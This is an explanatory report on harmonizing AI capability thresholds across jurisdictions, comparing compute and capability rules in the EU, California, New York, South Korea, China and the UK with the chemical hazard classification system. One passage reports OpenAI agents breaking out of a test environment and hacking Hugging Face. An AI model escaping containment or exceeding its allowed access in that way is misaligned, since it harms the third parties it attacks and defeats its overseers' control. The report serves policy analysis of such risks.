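# Harmonizing AI capability thresholds across countries: lessons from chemical hazard classes and food safety limits

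## What a capability threshold is, and what it means to harmonize one

A capability threshold is a level of AI model ability, set in advance, at which specified safety measures or restrictions apply. For example, a company might decide that once a model can break into a well-defended computer network without human help, only vetted customers may use it. Several AI companies have published such thresholds, and governments have begun to write related ones into law.

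AI capability thresholds differ between companies and between countries. Harmonizing them means bringing the rules of several jurisdictions closer together, which can range from sharing a vocabulary to setting identical limits. This work has barely started for AI, but governments have tried it with other hazards. A UN system sorts dangerous chemicals into common classes, and an international commission sets limits for pesticide and drug residues in food.

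### The four parts of a threshold rule

Any threshold rule has four parts: the harm it concerns, the test or indicator that stands in for that harm, the value that triggers the rule, and the action that follows. For a speed limit, the harm is death and injury on the road, the indicator is a car's speed on a radar gun, the value might be 50 kilometers per hour, and the action is a fine. Each part can change while the others stay the same. For example, two towns can both set a limit of 50, but one might fine speeding drivers while the other only displays their speed on a sign.

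A threshold is a tripwire when crossing it obliges someone to take a specified action. People who work on AI disagree about whether that action is part of the threshold itself. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked 166 experts about thresholds and defined a capability threshold as a set of capabilities together with adequate safeguards. They added that other people use the term for the capabilities alone and treat safeguards as the response. This matters in a negotiation because two governments could announce that they had agreed on a threshold when only one of them thought it had promised to act.

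The experts offered the least guidance on what action a threshold should trigger. They favored additional safeguards when a model crosses a capability threshold, but agreed that nobody yet knows which safeguards are adequate for which level of capability.

A government can also act without a published threshold. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline and complained that the order did not specify the national security concerns, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department ended the restrictions on June 30 after a review. On the day of the order, outsiders could see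 no stated harm, test or value behind it, so another government could not check whether the same facts would have triggered its own rules.

### Hazard, risk and three kinds of threshold

A hazard is something that can cause harm. Risk also takes into account how likely and how severe the harm is under actual exposure. *Hazard vs. Risk*, from the EU's food safety authority (EFSA), gives the example of a shark in the sea, which is a hazard that creates a risk when someone swims with it. An AI model that can write working attack software is a hazard in the same sense. How much risk it creates depends on who can use it, what they want, and how well their targets can defend themselves.

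A risk threshold is a level of expected or probable harm, fixed in advance, above which people do not accept an activity without further protection. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects examples from other industries. Under US aviation rules, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. In many industries that use two such levels, operators whose risk falls between them must reduce it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

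To use a limit like that for AI, someone has to estimate the risk. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, do so for each route to harm with a simple product:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

Suppose criminals attempt a type of network attack 1,000 times a year, 2 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. Expected harm is $20 million a year. If a new AI model raises the success rate to 3 percent, expected harm rises to $30 million, of which $10 million is due to the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the part due to AI by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for access through a public interface and lower for restricted access. It can exceed 1 if anyone can download the model, since users can then remove its safeguards. With a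 factor of 0.1 for release only to vetted customers, the same model with the same abilities would add $1 million instead of $10 million.

The arithmetic is easy, but the inputs are mostly guesses. Anterola and colleagues call their cyberattack figures illustrative, and they judge the evidence on biological weapons too limited to support any number.

Capability thresholds avoid much of this difficulty, because evaluators can test what a model does more easily than they can estimate what people will do with it. But capability is only a proxy for risk. A threshold based on capability alone doesn't account for how many people want to misuse the model or how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend combining capability thresholds with risk thresholds. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then works out how a model's abilities could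 lead to harm, and looks for the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company or regulator bases day-to-day decisions mainly on it. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, experts were exactly neutral on average about making a risk threshold a strict rule for release, mainly because they did not trust current risk estimates.

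A compute threshold is the amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which a rule applies to a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers can count operations easily and forecast the total before training ends. But training compute predicts capability only roughly, and risk even more roughly. It has also become a weaker guide because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, developers can now improve a model's results by using more computation when it runs, which a count of training operations leaves out. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look.

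### Degrees of harmonization

The least demanding degree of harmonization is a shared vocabulary. Governments agree on names for levels of danger, and each decides for itself what to do about them. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes an international system of AI risk categories, modeled on the scale that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to rate nuclear events. If officials in two countries both put a model in category four, they would understand each other, but neither country would have to restrict the model.

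With shared tests, governments also measure capabilities in the same way, so a score from one country means the same thing in another. Each government can still choose its own trigger value. Most further harmonization depends on shared tests, because countries that agree on a limit but measure it differently are in practice applying different limits.

A common floor is a minimum requirement that all parties accept while each stays free to be stricter. Anterola and colleagues use "harmonization" in roughly this sense for AI companies, to mean a common minimum and a shared way of measuring. Parties can agree on a floor without sharing a philosophy of regulation. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that the two countries could agree in advance on warning signs, and on development steps that would slow or pause when those signs appear, without settling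 their differences over privacy, censorship or military use. Wagman once chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that fights money laundering. Her proposal appeared in a magazine and is not evidence that either government would accept such terms.

Under an identical limit, every country uses the same value and none can be stricter. This suits exporters, because a product that is legal in one country is legal in all of them. It is also much harder to negotiate, since any country that starts with a stricter rule has to explain to its public why it is relaxing it.

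Under mutual recognition, one jurisdiction accepts another's tests or decisions without repeating them. It comes last because it requires each government to rely on officials and laboratories it does not control. The order is not strict, since some mutual recognition is possible without identical limits. A government can accept a foreign test report and still apply its own, stricter limit to the result.

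### One test result, two decisions

Suppose evaluators test a new model on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. (Anterola and colleagues draw on results from a real test range of this size.) The model completes 24 steps on its own. The governments of countries A and B receive the same report on the same day. Country A limits the model to vetted users, and country B does nothing.

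The two rules may concern different harms. Country A's law might cover large financial losses, while country B's covers only attacks that could kill people, such as those on hospitals or power grids. Officials in B could find the report alarming and still conclude that an office network falls outside their law.

Or the countries may use different indicators. Country A counts completed steps. Country B looks at uplift, meaning how much better people perform a harmful task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. Its experts believe that skilled criminals could already complete 24 steps with existing software. Companies already differ in this way. Anterola and colleagues compared an OpenAI cyber threshold, which depends on what a model can do, with a Google DeepMind one, which depends on how much expected harm the model adds. They concluded that the same model could cross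 the first without crossing the second.

Even if both countries count steps, their trigger values may differ, say 20 in country A and 28 in country B. Better evidence might narrow this gap but may never close it, because people differ in how much danger they will accept. At a workshop held by the UK's AI Security Institute and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, participants described thresholds as full of value judgments and warned that precise probabilities can hide those judgments. The OECD summarized the workshop in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which has the same main title as the paper by Koessler and colleagues.

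The last possibility is that the model crossed the threshold in both countries and only the required action differs. Country B's law may require its testing institute only to write a report. This is probably common. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of 19 countries and the EU, none of them home to a developer of the most advanced models. Only 22 percent of the provisions in the study were in binding law, and almost none of the bodies set up to evaluate models had the power to act on the results.

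The four cases need different remedies, although they look the same from the outside because in each case one government acted and the other did not. A shared test would align A's and B's decisions if their indicators differ, but it would change nothing if B's institute has no authority. Negotiators therefore need to know which part of the rule differs before they choose a degree of harmonization.

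The example also assumes that both governments can see the result, which they may not be able to do. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that the UK's institute, one of the best-known government testers, would not get access to new models from the two companies. A government without access has no result to compare with its threshold.

### Reasons for and against

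The main reason to harmonize is that models and their harms cross borders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes 64.5 percent of the notable AI models of 2024 to developers in the United States and 24.2 percent to developers in China, yet people use these models almost everywhere. A country with a careful rule can still suffer an attack by someone using a model from a country without one. One government's decisions about a model can also affect users in other countries. When the US government began to relax its June 2026 restrictions, Anthropic first restored Mythos 5 to a group of US organizations. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the company was still working with the US government on access for partners abroad.

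Developers may also move to countries with weaker rules, and governments may weaken their own rules to keep developers from leaving. Anterola and colleagues see the same pressure among companies, since one company's looser trigger gives its competitors a reason to follow. A floor limits how far this can go. The argument is plausible, but it rests mostly on incentives, and it is hard to say how often AI developers have moved, or threatened to move, because of a safety threshold.

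A developer that sells in twenty countries, each with its own test, pays for twenty rounds of evaluation, and each government needs specialists to run or check its test. Shared tests would spare small countries much of that expense.

Harmonization also has drawbacks. If every government relies on the same test and it misses a dangerous ability, they all miss it. With separate national tests, one might catch it. Countries also lose the chance to learn from different rules. Where one government restricts a type of model and its neighbor does not, both can later see the restriction's benefits and drawbacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists reduced regulatory experimentation among the drawbacks of international coordination, along with lost sovereignty and slow negotiations. Slow negotiations are a serious problem when models improve from month to month.

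The strength of these objections depends on the degree of harmonization. They are strong against an identical limit. They are weaker against a common floor, because countries can still experiment with stricter rules, though not looser ones, and a country that thinks the floor is too weak can act earlier on its own. Shared tests carry most of the danger that countries will all make the same mistake, which is a reason to let governments run additional tests of their own.

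Experts tend to favor harmonization. On a scale from -2 to 2, those whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed in 2024 gave an average score of 1.14 to the statement that thresholds should be internationally harmonized, and 1.56 to the statement that outsiders should be able to verify them. The first statement did not distinguish between degrees of harmonization, so someone who wanted only common terms could agree with it as readily as someone who wanted a single global limit. More than 60 percent of the respondents who gave a location lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or France, so the result is a poor guide to opinion in countries such as China or India.

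In practice, a harmonized threshold can be judged by whether the same model, with the same result, triggers at least the same minimum action everywhere. Country A passes if it does more than the minimum. If the agreed minimum is to limit the model to vetted users, country B fails when its institute only publishes a report, even if its law repeats the agreed definition word for word.

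## Comparing the thresholds that governments use now

Few governments have set a legal threshold for a dangerous AI capability, with a test and a score. Several use training compute to decide which models or companies a law covers, then require those companies to define their own capability thresholds. China requires an assessment before public release, but the assessment mainly concerns content. The UK tests advanced models but has no statute that specifies what should follow from the results.

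### The promise made in Seoul

Much of the current approach goes back to a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments ("frontier" models are the most advanced general-purpose ones). Each promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" without adequate safeguards, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. At the same summit, 27 countries and the EU also resolved to identify thresholds for severe risk, in preparation for the next summit in Paris in February 2025.

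The Paris declaration did not contain the thresholds that governments had promised, and the US and the UK did not sign it. Some companies did publish safety frameworks, but these mostly list abilities that call for stronger safeguards. Naming an intolerable risk is harder, because a company would have to state the amount and probability of harm it refuses to accept.

Only the format of a frontier safety policy survived. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, describe this as a policy in which a developer commits in advance to safety measures that apply when a model crosses specific capability thresholds. They find versions of it in EU and US state rules, recommend that China require it too, and see a global convergence. That convergence is only on having such a document, and the thresholds in it can still differ from one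 company to the next.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk." It defines these mainly as models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the underlying threshold is based on capability and moves as the best models improve. Because that threshold is hard to apply, the Act presumes that a model meets it if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as having systemic risk, for example because of its abilities or its number of users.

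Developers of these models must test them, reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. They do not need the Commission's permission to release a model.

A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. It is voluntary, but as Zhang and colleagues explain, a developer that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act. The Code covers four kinds of risk:

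- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over a model
- sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

Developers that follow the Code define "systemic risk tiers" based on measurable abilities. At least one tier must describe abilities that current models do not have. Developers also estimate when they might build a model that goes beyond their highest tier, so that authorities can prepare. But each developer sets the boundaries between its own tiers, so two developers could comply fully while using different limits for the same danger.

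### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. The definition, which the California Department of Technology reproduces in *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, counts operations from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding good results. The strictest duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had annual revenue above $500 million.

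These large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law* summarizes the law's definition of catastrophic risk as a model's potential to cause death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or property damage above $1 billion, by enabling weapons, committing serious crimes or escaping its developer's control. Large developers also send risk assessments to the state's emergency services office every three months, unless they specify another schedule.

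The figures of 50 people and $1 billion define only the size of the harm, so they are not a risk threshold. The law sets no probability above which a developer must hold a model back, and it does not prescribe how to assess the danger. According to a California Assembly analysis of the bill, developers only have to explain whether and how they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks.

The law takes this light approach because lawmakers lack evidence. In *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing the law, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) warn that early rules may entrench policies that do not work, while waiting may leave society exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies the power to check their claims.

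New York and Illinois have followed California in passing laws on frontier AI. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws, which all center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on January 1, 2027, uses California's compute figure and its definition of catastrophic harm, but the reporting deadlines differ. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, California gives them 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the EU's Code gives them two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

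The first prominent case to test California's SB 53 came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). A rule based on mass casualties and billion-dollar losses can easily miss an event that reveals a dangerous ability but causes neither. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the hack it asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

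California may move away from letting companies choose their own standards. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a November announcement by the Governor of California, recommends that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training and deployment. The state would also gain the power to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law.

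### South Korea and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Its safety duties apply to systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP. The government set this threshold by decree, so it can change it without a new act. Developers of such systems must identify, assess and reduce risks across the system's life, prepare for safety incidents and submit the results to the science ministry. A company that ignores a corrective order faces a small fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), and the ministry announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines.

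The UK has no equivalent statute. Its AI Security Institute tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and publishes some of its findings, but it relies on developers for access, which they can withhold, as Kelly's September 2026 report on OpenAI and Anthropic indicated. The institute can still produce some of the best evidence available to any government, but British law attaches no consequence to that evidence.

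### China

China regulates the release of AI services more directly than the EU or California does. Under the Interim Measures of August 2023, providers of public-facing generative AI that could influence public opinion or mobilize people must register their models and pass a security assessment before launch. These requirements do not depend on compute. According to Zhang and colleagues, providers must show, among other things, that their models uphold "core socialist values," avoid discrimination and respect individual rights. A national standard from April 2025 adds 31 categories of risk and numerical pass marks for some tests. The standard is not legally binding, but it spells out what the Measures require.

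These rules mostly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. A separate, non-binding document, the national AI Safety Governance Framework, discusses catastrophic risks such as weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. A standards committee and the country's computer emergency response team published it in 2024 and updated it in 2025. It grades risks by how people use a system, at what scale, and how intelligent the system is.

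The closest Chinese counterpart to a capability threshold comes from outside government. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. Under the framework, a model that approaches a "yellow line" needs stronger protection and more oversight, and one that crosses a "red line" may face restrictions on further development or release. The thresholds cover cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. Companies do not have to adopt the framework.

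Chinese institutions have also begun to measure dangerous abilities. Zhang and colleagues describe a November 2025 report in which a government-affiliated research institute evaluated fifteen code-generating models and judged two high risk. One concern was how often non-experts produced complete attack code. This resembles uplift, which some Western companies use in their thresholds.

Some experts in China favor thresholds based on capabilities rather than training compute. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report written mainly in Beijing for the World Internet Conference, defines frontier AI by its abilities and deliberately sets no compute threshold. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing models before deployment against capability thresholds set in advance. The report also assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern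 frontier AI. Fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, so officials in most of the 24 countries might never learn that a model had exceeded a threshold.

### Proposals in the US Congress

The United States has no federal statute with an AI capability threshold. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were before Congress in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so a federal rule would set a minimum standard for every state.

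Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to licensing because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and has no binding federal safety standards. Its revised version adds recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026).

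The executive branch acts case by case. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would effectively formalize the Trump administration's current approach. The SI Force, a White House body, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

The table sets out these rules by the four parts of a threshold rule.

| Rule | Harm | Test or indicator | Trigger value | Action |
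|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious effects on health, safety, rights or society | Training compute, as a proxy for the most advanced abilities | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Notify the Commission, test, reduce risks, report incidents |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Four kinds of catastrophic risk | Evaluations of the model | Tiers that each developer defines | Safeguards in the developer's own framework |
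| California SB 53 | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Training compute and company revenue | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California | As in California | Similar duties, with 72-hour incident reports |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Safety incidents over a system's life | Training compute | 10^26 FLOP | Assess and reduce risks, submit results to the ministry |
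| China's Interim Measures | Mainly prohibited content, discrimination and unreliable services | Type of public service and a security assessment | A pass in the assessment | Register and pass before launch |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI framework (voluntary) | Cyberattacks, biological threats, loss of control and others | Capability tests | Yellow and red lines | More safeguards, then limits on development or release |
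| UK testing | Threats to security and public safety | Government tests of models | None in law | None in law |
| US federal proposals | Catastrophic harm | Evaluations under a new regulator | Not settled | Government power to block a model |

The harm column shows much more agreement than the values and actions do. Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control appear in European, American and Chinese documents, although the binding Chinese rules concentrate on other matters.

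### One model under every rule

Suppose a US company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a general-purpose model using 5 × 10^25 FLOP. In tests, the model breaks into well-defended networks without human help. The company wants to offer it to the public in every country on the same day.

In the EU, the model is at five times the presumption threshold. The company must notify the Commission, test the model and reduce its systemic risks, but it can then release the model without waiting for approval.

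In California, the same model is at half the training compute threshold for a frontier model. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to the National Law Review, so this model doesn't need one. That remains true even if the company has trained a larger model and therefore already has a published framework. But California adds up all the training, so if the company later put another 6 × 10^25 FLOP into reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.1 × 10^26 and the model would be covered.

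The result would be the same under New York's law from January. The model also falls below South Korea's compute threshold for safety duties, although other parts of the Korean law, such as the requirement to label AI-generated content, apply regardless of compute.

In China, the company would have to register the service and pass the security assessment first. A chatbot trained with a thousandth of the compute would face the same requirements if it could influence public opinion. The model might fail because of its political answers, while its hacking ability might receive less attention.

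In the UK, the company could launch without any approval specific to advanced AI. The AI Security Institute might test the model beforehand if the company agreed. Under the MONITOR Act, the company would need federal approval if the model met the definition of advanced in the final text. Even without a new law, the US government could try to restrict the model by order, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June.

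The model's ability to break into networks matters for the EU risk assessment and possibly for a decision in Washington, but it doesn't affect whether the California, New York or Korean safety duties apply. If the company had instead used 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model with no dangerous abilities, that model would exceed all three thresholds.

### Regulatory cultures

Regulatory culture means a jurisdiction's settled habits about how much proof to require, who must supply it, and whether to act before or after harm occurs.

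Governments that take a precautionary approach may restrict something before they have firm proof of harm, whereas those that take a cost-benefit approach first estimate whether a rule's benefits justify its costs. Estimates of benefits and costs are unreliable for a new AI model, so much depends on who bears the burden of proof. A precautionary regulator would make the developer show that the model is safe enough, while a regulator that relies on cost-benefit analysis would usually have to justify its own intervention.

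Governments also differ in when they step in. China's filing system and the MONITOR Act require approval before release. SB 53 relies on disclosure and penalizes companies that break their duties. The SAFE AI Act would let people harmed by a model's unintended actions recover their losses from its developer. Liability works poorly for the largest disasters, since a company cannot pay for damage that far exceeds its assets.

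A third difference is who writes the standard. Chinese authorities specify much of what an assessment covers. California and the EU's Code leave companies to set the capability thresholds, though the EU gives the Commission more power to judge whether a company's choices are adequate.

The contrast between a cautious Europe and a permissive America is too simple to explain these differences. The best-known test of it is *The Reality of Precaution* (2011), edited by Jonathan Wiener and colleagues, which combined about a dozen case studies with a comparison of 100 risks from 1970 to 2004, drawn at random from a list of nearly 3,000. Overall, Europe and the United States were about equally precautionary, though Europe became slightly more so relative to the United States in the later years. They differed more on individual risks. Europe was stricter about genetically modified crops, for example,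 while the United States was stricter about fine-particle air pollution and the possible spread of mad cow disease through donated blood.

The study ended long before modern AI, and its results depend on how researchers score very different rules on one scale. Still, AI regulation fits the pattern fairly well. The EU has a lower compute threshold and a broader statute than the US, but it lets developers release models without a license. The US government has ordered models off the market, and one bill before Congress is more restrictive than the EU's law. China strictly screens what models say but has only voluntary guidance on catastrophic capabilities.

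A country's general reputation is therefore a poor guide to what it will accept in negotiations. A government that resists broad AI regulation might agree to a strict rule about one danger, particularly if it already treats that danger as a security problem. Regulatory procedures may be harder to change. For example, a regulator that has always relied on companies' disclosures would need new staff and legal powers before it could approve models in advance.

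### Capable models below the compute line

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Some of these models used considerably less, and some advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet IT之家. backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the initial run. California also counts those stages, so a difference in counting methods doesn't explain the result.

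"Most" allows exceptions, and a commenter on the same post noted that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more compute. In early 2025, Anthropic told the programmer Willison (2025) that Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model but that future ones would be much bigger. Contrary to expectations, most of the company's new models were still under that threshold nearly two years later.

McCandlish attributes many recent gains to better algorithms. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 would take 10^26 in 2026 and 5 × 10^25 in 2027. California's rule would cover the 2025 version but not the 2027 one, although both could do the same things.

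The obvious fix is to lower the threshold. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10^25 FLOP for models from large developers. In the example, a tenfold cut would make up for about three years and four months of progress. If the computation needed halved every four months instead, the same cut would make up for only about 13 months. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more algorithmic research, so the shorter figure is worth planning for. A lower threshold would also cover more models that pose little danger, though a revenue condition would exempt small developers.

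Anthropic has an interest in how regulators set this threshold, but its proposal would not obviously favor the company. McCandlish said a lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company believes it trains more efficiently. Outsiders can't check whether it does, because the leading companies usually keep their training compute secret.

He also said the Hugging Face incident had fallen outside regulation because of the reliance on a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The state pointed to the reporting threshold instead. These explanations call for different fixes, because lowering the compute threshold would cover more models but would not change which incidents their developers must report.

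Some researchers are looking for another indicator. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Anthropic's chief science officer responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) by publishing his company's loss curve, but he argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss reflects better algorithms, which a count of operations misses, but it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn much of their skill at coding and science. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in capability.

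Compute can still serve as a first filter, as Koessler and colleagues recommended. McCandlish calls compute an important foundation of AI development, and wants regulators to also consider actual capabilities and the speed of AI-driven research. But a compute filter works only if dangerous models exceed the threshold. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is more likely than California's to catch this year's models, and the EU can also designate a model that falls below it.

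California has an early chance to close the gap, because its Department of Technology must assess by January 1, 2027 whether the state's definitions still fit the technology and recommend any changes to the legislature. The department must consider similar thresholds in international standards and federal law, and whether outsiders can verify that a definition covers a particular model. If the legislature moved to 10^25 FLOP, California and the EU would cover roughly the same large models, but developers would still have different obligations to each government.

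## Agreeing on classes before limits: the chemical hazard system

In the 1980s, rules for dangerous chemicals differed between countries, much as rules for AI models do now. The same product could count as toxic in one country and harmless in another. Governments eventually agreed on shared hazard classes in the Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS). This non-binding UN system is used to inform people how dangerous a chemical is, but each government decides what to do about it.

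### How negotiators built it

The differences burdened both companies and workers. *A Guide to The Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labeling*, published by OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, reports that some multinational companies counted more than 100 different sets of hazard communication rules for their products. In the United States alone, four federal agencies had their own requirements. Workers could see different warnings on the same substance, and many countries had no system at all.

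In 1992, governments at the UN's Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro called for a harmonized system of classification and labeling, "if feasible, by the year 2000." The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labor standards, had already started working on this. Its 1990 convention on chemicals required labels and safety data sheets, and governments needed a practical way to comply. The ILO identified four major systems to reconcile: those of the United States, Canada and the EU, and the UN's recommendations for transporting dangerous goods.

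No single organization had the expertise for the whole job, so a coordinating group divided it:

- The UN's transport experts, working with the ILO, took physical hazards such as fire and explosion.
- The OECD took hazards to health and the environment.
- The ILO took labels and safety data sheets, the documents that tell employers how to handle a product.

The coordinating group included governments, industry and workers, and it made decisions by consensus. It set ground rules early on that harmonization should not reduce protection, that regulators should accept valid data from existing tests, and that all existing systems would have to change. The last rule probably helped politically, because no government could present the result as a victory for its own system.

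The drafters compared the major systems, kept what already matched and negotiated a compromise on the rest, according to *Comparison of Hazard Communication Requirements*, which compares the old US rule with the GHS. For physical hazards, they started from the transport criteria, which many countries already used. Even though they had four working systems to build on, they didn't finish until 2001, and a UN committee adopted the system in December 2002, ten years after Rio.

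### What the GHS covers and what it leaves to governments

The United Nations' *Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)* (tenth edition, 2023) harmonizes the criteria for putting a chemical in a hazard class, the warnings on its label, and the format of its safety data sheet. The criteria concern hazard, not risk.

Governments still make most decisions that depend on exposure, such as whether to ban a chemical, how much of it workers may breathe, and who may buy it. The GHS also allows different tests for health hazards, as long as the methods are scientifically sound and validated.

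The GHS fixes three of the four parts of a threshold rule (the harm, the indicator and the value) but only a small part of the fourth, the action. A chemical that meets the criteria gets a standard warning, and each country decides what else to do.

No international body classifies chemicals, either. Producers apply the criteria to their own products, and some governments publish official lists, which may be mandatory or advisory.

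### Two substances and a mixture

The class for acute oral toxicity, for example, uses the LD50 as its indicator. The LD50 is the single dose, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, that kills half of a group of test animals, so a lower LD50 means a more poisonous substance.

| Category | Oral LD50 (mg/kg) | Symbol | Signal word | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 5 | Skull and crossbones | Danger | Fatal if swallowed |
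| 2 | Above 5, up to 50 | Skull and crossbones | Danger | Fatal if swallowed |
| 3 | Above 50, up to 300 | Skull and crossbones | Danger | Toxic if swallowed |
| 4 | Above 300, up to 2,000 | Exclamation mark | Warning | Harmful if swallowed |
| 5 | Above 2,000, up to 5,000 | None | Warning | May be harmful if swallowed |

Under the old rules, a substance with an LD50 of 257 mg/kg was classed as "harmful" in the EU and "toxic" in US workplaces. The EU used "toxic" for values from 25 to 200 and "harmful" for values from 200 to 2,000, while the US workplace rule used "toxic" for values from 50 to 500. Under the GHS, the substance falls in Category 3 and gets a skull and crossbones in every country that has adopted that category.

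The boundary of 300 lies between the old European figure of 200 and the old American figure of 500, so both sides had to change some labels. Europe had to strengthen its warning for substances between 200 and 300. In the United States, a substance at 400 went from "toxic" to "harmful." But Category 4 also covers substances between 500 and 2,000, which the old US rule had not treated as acutely toxic. The promise not to reduce protection held for the US system as a whole, although some labels now carry weaker wording.

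A substance with an LD50 of 3,000 mg/kg belongs in Category 5, which is meant for substances that may endanger vulnerable people. But Dukeshire points out in *World-wide GHS implementation and its non-harmonized aspects* that many countries did not adopt this category. The EU and the US workplace rule both stop at Category 4, so neither classifies this substance as acutely toxic. Argentina's workplace rule includes every part of the GHS, according to *Obstacles and opportunities in GHS implementation and its links to trade* (2022), a report by UNITAR, the UN's training and research institute. A label there should warn that the substance may be harmful if swallowed.

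Most products are mixtures, and testing each one on animals would be slow and cruel. The GHS therefore lets producers estimate a mixture's toxicity from its ingredients:

100 ÷ toxicity estimate of the mixture = sum of (percentage of each ingredient ÷ its toxicity estimate)

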